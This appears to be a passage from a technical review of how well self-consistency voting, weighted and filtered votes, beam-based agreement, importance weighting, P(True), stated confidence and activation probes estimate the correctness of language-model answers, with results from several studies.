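On some tasks, the uncorrected vote share is close to the actual accuracy. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.95. The vote share's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.076 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.044 on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

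### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding's audit had much worse results on harder questions. For the audit, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The data include 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

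Ding calculated the rank correlation between the winner's share and whether the winner was right in twelve combinations of model, prompt and test. It was positive in all twelve, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. These figures look weaker than they are, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong label can't reach one. Ignoring ties, it relates to AUROC as

$$\rho = \sqrt{3a(1-a)}\,\bigl(2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1\bigr),$$

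where $a$ is the accuracy of the vote. The lowest value, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6, and the highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, to about 0.86. On AIME, then, agreement could rank answers quite well.

As a probability, the share did badly. The GPQA results were:

| Model and prompt | Average share | Accuracy of the vote | ECE | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Errors among these |
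|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 52% | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

In every row, the ECE nearly equals the average share minus the accuracy, so almost all of the calibration error is overconfidence. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other the most, but its votes were no more accurate than mini's. A system that accepted GPT-4.1's answers at 80% agreement would have accepted three-quarters of them, and almost half of those would have been wrong.

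Sampling noise can't explain these errors, since many of them recurred. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran the question got at least 80% agreement from GPT-4.1 with at most 30% of its samples correct. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the mistakes often persisted when the wording changed, although each question had only two or three participants on average.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the accuracy of the vote fell from 50% to 29%, according to a later paper by Althoubi. A model that tends to choose a certain letter when unsure will often give the same letter across samples, whatever answer it stands for.

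Samples can be statistically independent and still share a mistake. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 90%, about nine in ten independent samples will repeat it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reanalyses Ding's data to separate this agreement from any further dependence among the samples of a wrong run, which could arise if one participant's prompt pushed all 50 samples toward the same answer. Drawing more samples from the same prompt reduces neither the agreement nor the dependence.

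Asking a second company's model may not help enough either. In an exploratory check with three Claude models, Ding found similar overconfidence in the largest. The two smaller ones chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than would be expected by chance.

Because the participants didn't record which model versions they used, Ding repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 with mini on 48 GPQA questions, using fixed versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average share, 89% against 82%, but both models' votes were right 48% of the time. These models date from April 2025 and weren't trained to reason at length, so their error rates may not carry over to current models.

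### Why voting can hurt most questions and still help on average

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with about 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7. For each question, it compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64. Voting was less accurate on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

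Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Suppose there are three questions. On two of them, the right answer has a probability of 25% and a wrong answer has 60%. On the third, the right answer is the most likely, at 40%. A single sample is right 30% of the time on average. A vote over a very large number of samples is always wrong on the first two questions and always right on the third, so its average accuracy is 33%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy by 25 points on each of the first two questions and raises it by 60 points on the third.

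When a model gets only a third of the questions right, its most common answer to a question will usually be wrong, so Bahuguna's percentages are no reason to stop voting on such a test. They do show that sampling more answers can make a wrong answer look more certain.

Agreement was a poor guide to which votes to trust. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama was less accurate in this group than in its lowest-agreement group, though few questions reached such high agreement.

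Bahuguna also tested a rule that took eight samples, accepted the most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise held the full vote of 64. The rule used about two-thirds as many samples as always holding the full vote, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points. Stopping early when samples agreed therefore saved computation but didn't improve the answers.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

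Newer models usually reason at length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied whether this makes their votes more reliable, using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can turn these models' reasoning on or off, so each model can be compared with and without reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, eight times each, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

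The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five samples are wrong. If three of them give one answer and two give another, $C$ is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. If all five differ, $C$ is zero, and even a small group of right answers can win the vote.

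Turning on reasoning raised this measure in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. On MATH500's competition problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model. On GPQA, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74, although both modes chose from the same four options. Reasoning also reduces errors, so the two modes fail on different questions. But when Althoubi kept only the questions on which both modes made at least two errors, the measure still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

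The effect did not show in overall accuracy because there were far fewer questions where scattered errors could matter. Averaged over the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors of single samples, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Agreement separated correct answers from wrong ones slightly better with reasoning off, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.92 for the 8B model on MATH500 and 0.87 against 0.81 on the other benchmarks. Agreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore still informative, but unanimous samples are weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if the model's mistakes were scattered across different answers.

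Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests also limit how well any confidence score can rank answers. Gemma 3 12B was right on 38.6% of the GPQA questions. If it knew some answers and guessed the others at random, it knew about 18%, and more than half of its right answers were luck. Althoubi calculates that no score based on the model's output could then exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is weak but not as far below this limit as it is below a perfect 1. Lucky guesses may also partly explain why agreement did worse on GPQA than on AIME in Ding's audit.

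### Weighting the votes

If some outputs are more trustworthy than others, it seems sensible to give them more say. Weighted voting gives sample $i$, with answer $a_i$, a weight $w_i$ and returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i.$$

Weighting every sampled answer equally gives the ordinary vote. With unequal weights, the winning answer's share of the total weight no longer estimates its probability under the sampling distribution.

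When samples come from the model's unaltered distribution, a vote weighted by sequence probability estimates each answer's share under the power distribution with exponent 2, because each text's probability counts once in the sampling and again in the weight. In the Australian example, Sydney would therefore win the weighted vote, although Canberra wins with equal weights.

In the comparison by Zenn and Geiping mentioned earlier, which covered the Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, weighting by probability often lowered accuracy.

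Althoubi tried a wider range of vote weights, including the answer's log-probability, the length of the output, the number of hedging words and the model's check of its own answer. None of the 280 combinations of seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks beat plain voting significantly after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five reached the usual significance threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

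This test couldn't have detected a small improvement, because the benchmarks had only between 83 and 500 questions and the correction for 280 tests makes the significance threshold very strict. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, which is more informative than the test result. To overturn a five-to-three vote, the three samples would need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the other five, and such differences seem to be rare. Where the votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. On the largest benchmark, the average gain was 0.15 percentage points.

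An answer's probability is an especially poor weight for its vote after a long chain of reasoning. Bahuguna measured the gap in log-probability between the answer letter Qwen2.5 7B wrote and the next most likely letter. Even among samples that disagreed with the winning answer, the median gap was at least 20.4, or odds of roughly 700 million to one. The reasoning had already determined the answer by then, and the gap was about as large in these samples as in the rest.

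In a formula that combined six signals in Althoubi's data, a high answer probability counted toward correctness for Qwen3 8B with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. This reversal didn't occur in the 32B model.

### Why some studies report gains

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that weighting did help. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four sets of between 1,320 and 5,761 questions. They converted each sample's confidence $c_i$ into a weight

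$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}.$$

A very large $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a very small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the most confident sample. $T$ was chosen separately for each model and confidence measure, using a tenth of the questions and their correct answers.

Their best measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives the token "1" when asked whether its finished answer is right, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table compares it with three others.

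| Confidence measure | ECE after rescaling | Chance that the right answer of a pair gets more confidence | Samples a plain vote needs to match ten weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Each pair in the third column consists of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The best-calibrated measure was the least useful for voting because it hardly distinguished between the two. A score that is the same for every answer to a question can be perfectly calibrated, but weighting the votes by it doesn't change which answer wins.

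With ten samples, P(True) improved accuracy by an average of 1.1% in relative terms, so a plain vote that was right 70% of the time would improve to about 70.8%. The saving in samples sounds much larger because a plain vote needs many extra samples to achieve even a small gain in accuracy.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their main results imply. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over many thousands of questions, so they could detect a gain of under one percentage point. Althoubi tested whether any single combination gave a clear gain on a few hundred questions. The tuning also mattered. A plain vote needed 18.6 samples to match ten weighted by P(True) with the conversion formula, but only 14.8 without it.

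Training can make a model's confidence more or less useful for weighting votes. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three versions of a model. Weighting votes by confidence raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points after the paper's own confidence training and by 0.4 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points after a different kind of confidence training, which had left the model stating only a few distinct confidence values.

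### Discarding the least confident runs

The largest reported gains come from removing samples before the vote. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured confidence at each token as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most probable tokens. This is high when one token is nearly certain, because the others then have tiny probabilities. They averaged it over the whole output or over parts of it, such as the last 2,048 tokens.

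Three reasoning models each generated 512 outputs per question. The table shows some of the results on two mathematics competitions, HMMT and AIME. The weighted vote weights each answer by the average confidence over the whole output. The last column shows a weighted vote among only the tenth of the outputs with the most confident endings, about 51 per question.

| Model and competition | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top 10% only |
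|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, which agrees with Althoubi's result. Keeping the top tenth raised accuracy in 11 and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 2.3 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly. They suggest discarding only the bottom tenth as a safer choice, but this brought little or no gain in most cases.

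The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and DeepSeek's 14-point gain amounts to about four problems. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 repetitions, but these reused the same problems and the same pool of outputs, so they don't show how the method would do on other problems.

Althoubi didn't test filtering, and with eight samples the top tenth would be a single output. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar methods with 128 outputs per question. The results were nearly the same as a plain vote's, except with the strictest filter, which kept only a tenth of the outputs (about 13) and did worse. The paper attributes the weaker performance to the smaller number of outputs. Confidence may also help less on hard questions. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that confidence based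 on token probabilities often fails to separate right from wrong reasoning on difficult problems, where a plain vote is also most likely to fail.

After filtering, the winner's share is computed only from the outputs that passed the filter. If a wrong answer tends to come with confident reasoning, its share can rise from 40% of all outputs to 90% of those that remain. Fu and colleagues also describe a faster version that stops sampling once the winner has 95% of the weighted vote. The final share is then biased upward, because sampling continues while the share is low and stops when it happens to be high.

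### Voting over power samples

A vote can also use samples from the power distribution. For one-token answers, this raises the leading answer's share of the vote exactly as lowering the temperature does, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

For longer outputs, the effect on accuracy depends on the task. In Zenn and Geiping's experiments with Qwen3 models, voting over power samples mostly beat ordinary self-consistency on MATH500 but did worse on GPQA and MMLU. Also weighting the power samples by probability made no consistent difference.

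The samples may also be far from independent. Power-SMC, the faster of the power samplers described earlier, copies promising partial texts and drops others, so many of its final outputs share a beginning and some are identical. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, found that 32 outputs for a MATH500 problem included only about 13 distinct texts on average. A gentler copying rule raised this to about 15. A standard error that treats the 32 outputs as independent would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in the vote share.

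Ahmadi and colleagues merge identical texts, group the rest by answer and return the answer with the most distinct texts. In 28 of 30 comparisons, this vote was at least as accurate as drawing one output according to its weight. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH500, it raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.4% with the usual copying rule and from 78.0% to 81.4% with the gentler one. They didn't compare this with a plain vote over 32 ordinary samples, so the gain may come from voting rather than from the power distribution.

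Merging duplicates makes the vote share harder to interpret. In the Australian example, once every text has appeared, Canberra has four distinct texts and Sydney has one, so Canberra would get 80% of the merged vote even if the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.90. Merging removes repeated votes from long chains of reasoning, where identical texts arise mainly from copying, but with short answers it discards the frequencies that made the vote share an estimate of probability.

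## Choosing a confidence estimate for the decoder in use

A user can choose the decoder that gives the best answers and compute the confidence separately. In the Australian example, beam search of width 2 returned "Sydney". The user could then pass that text back through the unaltered model to get its probability, 0.40, or draw new samples at temperature 1, about 40% of which would name Sydney. Neither number depends on how the decoder found the text.

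Calculating confidence separately from decoding doesn't fully remove the decoder's influence, because the decoder still determines which text is scored. If it tends to select texts whose probability the model overestimates, the separate calculation can repeat the overestimate. How much this matters depends on which confidence estimate is used.

| Estimate | Access needed | Extra cost | What an altered decoder can change |
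|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Raw log-probabilities | None, or one pass over the finished text | Which text gets a score |
| Mean token entropy | The full next-token distribution | The same | The positions it averages over |
| Agreement with separate samples | Text | About ten more answers | Which answer gets a score |
| Semantic entropy | Text | About ten more answers | Nothing, if the samples are unaltered |
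| Probability that the answer is true | Log-probability of one token | One short request | Which answer the model judges |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens | The number itself |
| Probe on internal activations | Model weights and labelled answers | Very little after training | The text that produces the activations |

### Scoring the finished text

Sequence probability requires no extra model run if the software returns raw log-probabilities during generation. Otherwise the user runs the finished text through the model once, which is much faster than generating it because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. Sequence probability is a lower bound on the answer's probability, which also includes the probabilities of other wordings of the same answer. For a short answer with one natural wording, the sequence and answer probabilities are nearly equal.

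Mean token entropy also takes in the tokens that the decoder didn't choose. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid s_t)\,\log p(v \mid s_t).$$

A step with two options at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, and a step with options at 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy is the same whichever token the decoder picks, so unlike sequence probability, it may not reflect a very unlikely choice.

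*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sum of these entropies, averaged over unaltered samples, equals the entropy of the model's whole distribution over texts. Estimating that entropy this way usually takes fewer samples than averaging the texts' negative log-probabilities. In the Australian example, the true value is 1.50. With top-p at 0.5, every sample starts with "Canberra" and gives 2.06, even when the entropies are computed from raw probabilities, because the decoder never samples the branch where the next token is certain.

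Computing token entropy or negative log-probability from probabilities that the decoder has modified distorts both scores. In tests by Hashimoto and colleagues, the average token entropy of Llama 2 7B on factual questions was 0.13 with greedy decoding and 0.05 with DoLa. Diverse beam search, which penalises candidates for resembling each other, produced an average negative log-probability of 1,752 on the same questions, compared with 8 for greedy decoding. No sensible short answer is that improbable, so the score probably includes the penalty.

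For reasoning models, the usefulness of token probabilities also depends on the model family. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then assigned nearly all the probability to that option's letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities were often about as well calibrated as those of base models, or better.

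### Comparing the answer with fresh samples

To measure agreement, the user draws $M$ samples at temperature 1 and averages their similarity to the returned answer $y^*$:

$$\hat A(y^*) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s(y^{(i)}, y^*).$$

If the similarity $s$ is 1 for texts that give the same answer and 0 otherwise, this estimates the probability of the returned answer under the model's own distribution. It extends the four-step temperature-1 procedure to answers from any decoder. The returned answer doesn't need to win the vote or even appear among the samples.

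The similarity can also take values between 0 and 1. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured it with a separate model that estimates how likely one text is to imply the other. The average may then rank answers well, but it is no longer a probability, because two different answers can have a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0.

Semantic entropy uses the same samples to measure how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers:

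$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\,\log P(a \mid x).$$

For the Australian question, semantic entropy is 0.67 whether the decoder returns Canberra or Sydney, while agreement is 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Semantic entropy therefore suits decisions about the question, such as whether to answer it at all, and agreement suits decisions about a particular answer.

Published semantic entropies don't all use this formula. Fadeeva and colleagues' version for random samples gives every group equal weight when averaging the negative log-probabilities. It gives 1.20 when nine of ten samples agree and 0.69 when they split five to five, so the more certain question gets the higher uncertainty score. The weighted formula gives 0.33 and 0.69 for the same cases. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language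 Models*, found that weighting the groups by their probability worked better than an earlier implementation that didn't estimate the entropy properly.

### Replacing samples with weighted beams

Random sampling often produces duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. For answers of a few tokens, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17% for answers of eight or more tokens. Repeats are needed when the only way to estimate a text's probability is to count how often it appears. A user with log-probabilities already knows the probability of each sampled text, and so gains more from a new text than from a repeat.

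Beam search always produces different texts. Fadeeva and colleagues take the $M$ texts $b^{(i)}$ in the final beam, weight each by its share of their total probability, and calculate agreement from these weights:

$$w_i = \frac{p(b^{(i)} \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(b^{(j)} \mid x)}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{beam}}(y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, s(b^{(i)}, y^*).$$

For one TriviaQA question, the ten beams included "sixth" at 31.4%, "6" at 16.9%, "6th" at 10.4% and "six" at 2.3%. Counted as one answer, these total 61.0%. The ten beams total 77.6%, so the answer's weighted confidence is 61.0/77.6, or 79%. Texts outside the beam hold the other 22.4% and could express any answer, so the answer's true probability under the model is between 61% and 83%. Random samples can't guarantee such a range. In this case, five of the ten random samples gave this answer.

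Fadeeva and colleagues also compare the two methods mathematically. Let $m$ be the total probability of the beams, and let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ be the average similarity to the returned answer inside and outside the beam. The true agreement is $m\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\mu_{\text{out}}$, while the beam estimate is $\mu_{\text{in}}$. Its error is therefore $(1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})$, the same on every run. Random samples are right on average but have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/M$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the similarity. Beams are more accurate when

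$$(1-m)\,\lvert\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}\rvert < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Users know neither $\mu_{\text{out}}$ nor $\sigma$. Fadeeva and colleagues put in the largest possible values, 1 for the gap and 1/2 for $\sigma$, and conclude that beams beat sampling whenever

$$m > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}.$$

For ten beams, the threshold is 0.842. In the test, 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met it, as did 30% to 40% of the questions with answers of up to three tokens.

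The last step of the proof is mistaken because using the largest possible $\sigma$ overstates the sampling error and makes the threshold too low. Suppose ten beams hold 85% of the probability and all give the returned answer, while every text outside the beam gives a different one. The beam estimate is then 100% when the true value is 85%, an error of 15 points, while ten random samples have a standard error of only 11 points. Because $\sigma^2$ is at least $m(1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})^2$, beams are guaranteed to do at least as well whenever $m > M/(M+1)$. For ten beams this threshold is 0.909, so the share of questions with a guarantee is probably below 22.7%. The condition with $\sigma$ still holds, and beams can do better well below either threshold if the texts outside the beam resemble those inside.

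### Results on short answers

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Fadeeva and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B on six short-answer question sets, using ten samples or ten beams. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) to measure how well each confidence estimate ranks answers. The table averages their results over the six models, first with the greedy output as the returned answer and then with the top beam.

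| Estimate | PRR, greedy answer | PRR, top beam as answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is true | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Semantic entropy, random samples | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Agreement with random samples | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with weighted beams | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Weighted beams combined with sequence probability | 0.45 | 0.41 |

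For greedy answers, weighted beams beat random samples in all six models, by between 0.001 for the Qwen base model and 0.046 for the tuned Gemma model. Three of the six gains are no larger than the reported uncertainty of a single result, so the consistency across models is better evidence than any one of them. By dataset, PRR for the Gemma base model changed as follows:

| Dataset | Random samples | Weighted beams |
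|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Web Questions | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| CoQA | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.561 | 0.595 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.545 | 0.604 |

The advantage was clearest for the shortest answers and became negligible at about seven tokens. Three to five beams gave most of the advantage on TriviaQA, and two were enough on the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge. Semantic entropy also improved when Fadeeva and colleagues used beams, from 0.40 to 0.47 for the Gemma base model. They switched to the weighted formula at the same time, which may explain part of the gain.

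The last column of the first table helps show how much each confidence estimate depends on the decoder. When beam search chose the answer, the PRR of sequence probability fell by about a quarter, and that of agreement with random samples fell by about 15%. Part of each drop may come from the answers themselves, since the two columns being compared score different answers. Using fresh random samples seems to reduce the drop from beam search but not eliminate it.

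### Why beams can help when the top beam is wrong

A set of beams can give a sensible confidence even if its most probable text is a bad answer. In the Australian example, a beam wide enough for all five texts still ranks "Sydney" first, at 0.40. Returning the top beam ignores the four Canberra wordings, which together have 0.60, but the weighted estimate counts them, so its confidence in Sydney is correctly 40%.

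A beam that is too narrow loses this advantage. If the beam returns only two texts, "Sydney" at 0.40 and one Canberra wording at 0.15, the confidence in Sydney is 0.40/0.55, or 73%.

The same problem is worse for long outputs. In the earlier translation example, the empty text had a probability of 0.001 and the best real translation had 0.0008. Among ten beams, the empty text would get at least 12% of the weight, although the model would produce it only once in a thousand samples. The ten beams hold less than 1% of the distribution, and their weights give little information about the rest. Before using the weights, it helps to add up the beams' raw probabilities to see how much of the distribution they cover.

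### Reweighting samples from an altered distribution

Sometimes the only available samples come from a decoder with altered settings. Importance weighting can correct their frequencies. If the samples come from a distribution $q$, each one counts in proportion to how much more probable it is under the model's own distribution $p$:

$$\hat P(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,B(y^{(i)})=a} \frac{p(y^{(i)} \mid x)}{q(y^{(i)} \mid x)}.$$

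The weight is the exponential of the raw log-probability minus the processed one. At temperature 0.5, the Australian model produces "Sydney" with probability 0.308 and each Canberra wording with probability 0.173. The weights are 0.40/0.308 = 1.30 for Sydney and 0.15/0.173 = 0.87 for Canberra. If seven of ten samples say Canberra and three say Sydney, the estimates are

$$\text{Canberra: } \frac{7 \times 0.87}{10} = 0.61, \qquad \text{Sydney: } \frac{3 \times 1.30}{10} = 0.39.$$

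The unweighted share of 70% for Canberra falls to 61%, close to the true 60%.

Both probabilities have to be for the complete text and include the rescaling at every step. Fadeeva and colleagues tried weights of $p^{1-1/\tau}$, which leave out the factors $Z_\tau(s_t)$. Those weights would put Canberra at 86% in this example. With them, PRR on TriviaQA was 0.703 at temperature 0.7 and 0.742 at temperature 1, where no weights are needed. This comparison isn't a fair test of importance weighting, because the weights were wrong at every temperature except 1.

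Re and colleagues state that the method works only if $q$ gives some probability to every text that contributes to the answer. Truncation violates this condition. With top-p at 0.5, the decoder in the Australia example can produce only two Canberra wordings, each with probability 0.50 and a weight of 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. Ten samples give estimates of 0.30 for Canberra and zero for Sydney. If the user also divides by the total weight, as many programs do, Canberra gets 100%. More samples won't help, because weighting can't correct for texts the decoder never produces.

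The average weight can reveal the problem. Over many samples, it approaches the model's total probability for the texts the decoder can still produce, which is 0.30 here. An average far below one means that the samples miss much of the model's distribution. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it can produce only one text.

Correcting old samples is hard for long texts even without truncation. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 per token, a 20-token answer has a total of 1 and needs only a few samples, since $e^1$ is about 3. A 500-token answer has a total of 25, and $e^{25}$ is about 72 billion. For an answer that long, drawing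 new samples at temperature 1 takes far less compute than correcting the old ones.

Aichberger and colleagues use importance weighting for a different purpose, to find alternative answers that ordinary sampling would take a long time to produce. Their method identifies the words that matter most to the meaning of a first answer, replaces one with a likely word that would change that meaning, and lets the model finish the sentence. In a sentence about Einstein proposing the theory of relativity, it would try replacing the name before it tried replacing the verb. The weights then correct for the bias introduced by deliberately searching for different answers. On question-answering tasks, this method beat ordinary sampling and used less computation.

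### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether its finished answer is true. A user can compute it for an answer from any decoder, but the method assumes that the model can recognise its own mistakes.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced this method and found that, without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own temperature-1 samples before the question also helped considerably with short answers, but less with programs and worked mathematical solutions. Low-temperature samples would be a poor substitute because five copies of one answer would show the model no alternatives.

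Later results for P(True) vary widely. Taubenfeld and colleagues found it the best of four weights for voting, but in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests it ranked answers barely better than chance. Müller and colleagues found that many tuned models gave nearly every long answer a P(True) close to 1, whether right or wrong.

Stated confidence can be read from the model's text output, so it works with any interface, although the decoder also affects it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared it with P(True) on multiple-choice questions, asking each model about all four options in turn. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over their six models.

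| Method | Base models | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Only one option in four is right, so a model that stated 100% for every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned models' stated percentages had an ECE close to that. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced these errors, but a user still needs labelled answers to measure the remaining error.

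### Training a probe on internal activations

A probe is a small model that predicts correctness from a language model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes for models that judge which of two responses is better. They fitted the probes to the activations at the last token of the judge's output by minimising the Brier score, and chose the layer that worked best on separate data. The judge stated its uncertainty before its verdict, so the probe could use that too. They trained on about 23,000 labelled comparisons. At test time, the probe needs one output from the judge and takes about a tenth as much compute as a vote over ten samples.

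The table compares ECE for two judges. The first benchmark resembles the training data, while the probes had seen nothing from the other two.

| Judge and benchmark | Stated confidence | Vote share | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, PPE Correctness | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
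| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On RewardBench, which is easier, the probes were underconfident. Radharapu and colleagues point out that stated confidence looks good on this benchmark partly because a judge that is nearly always right can be nearly always certain and still be well calibrated. The probes also did less well with GPT-OSS 20B, where their ECE on JudgeBench was 0.126, compared with 0.100 for the vote share.

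A probe is trained on outputs from a particular decoder. Another decoder may produce different text and activations, so the probe needs retesting when the decoding settings change, just as it does when the benchmark changes.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor that takes only the question as input, so the decoder can't affect its score. For each training question, they drew 30 answers at temperature 1 and trained the predictor to estimate the fraction that were right. The score therefore estimates the chance that a single temperature-1 sample is right, which can be far from the accuracy of a vote or a beam-search answer. The predictor also transferred unevenly. When trained only on TriviaQA, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage.

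### Long answers

Confidence scores that are products over tokens shrink with length, so they fail on long answers. Müller and colleagues found this with claim-conditioned probability, which tries to ignore differences in wording. At each token, it compares the likely alternatives and counts as doubt only those that would contradict the text. The product still fell to nearly zero for both right and wrong answers, and one misjudged comparison could dominate the score.

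Of the four methods tested on long answers, only agreement on the final answer stayed well calibrated. It compares only the conclusions, so length has no direct effect on the score. However, it uses many tokens. For multiple-choice questions, the models assessed each of the four options separately, ten times each. At an average of about 2,400 tokens per response on GPQA, that is roughly 96,000 tokens per question. Agreement also doesn't measure whether individual claims in the reasoning are correct, and these may be wrong even if the conclusion is right.

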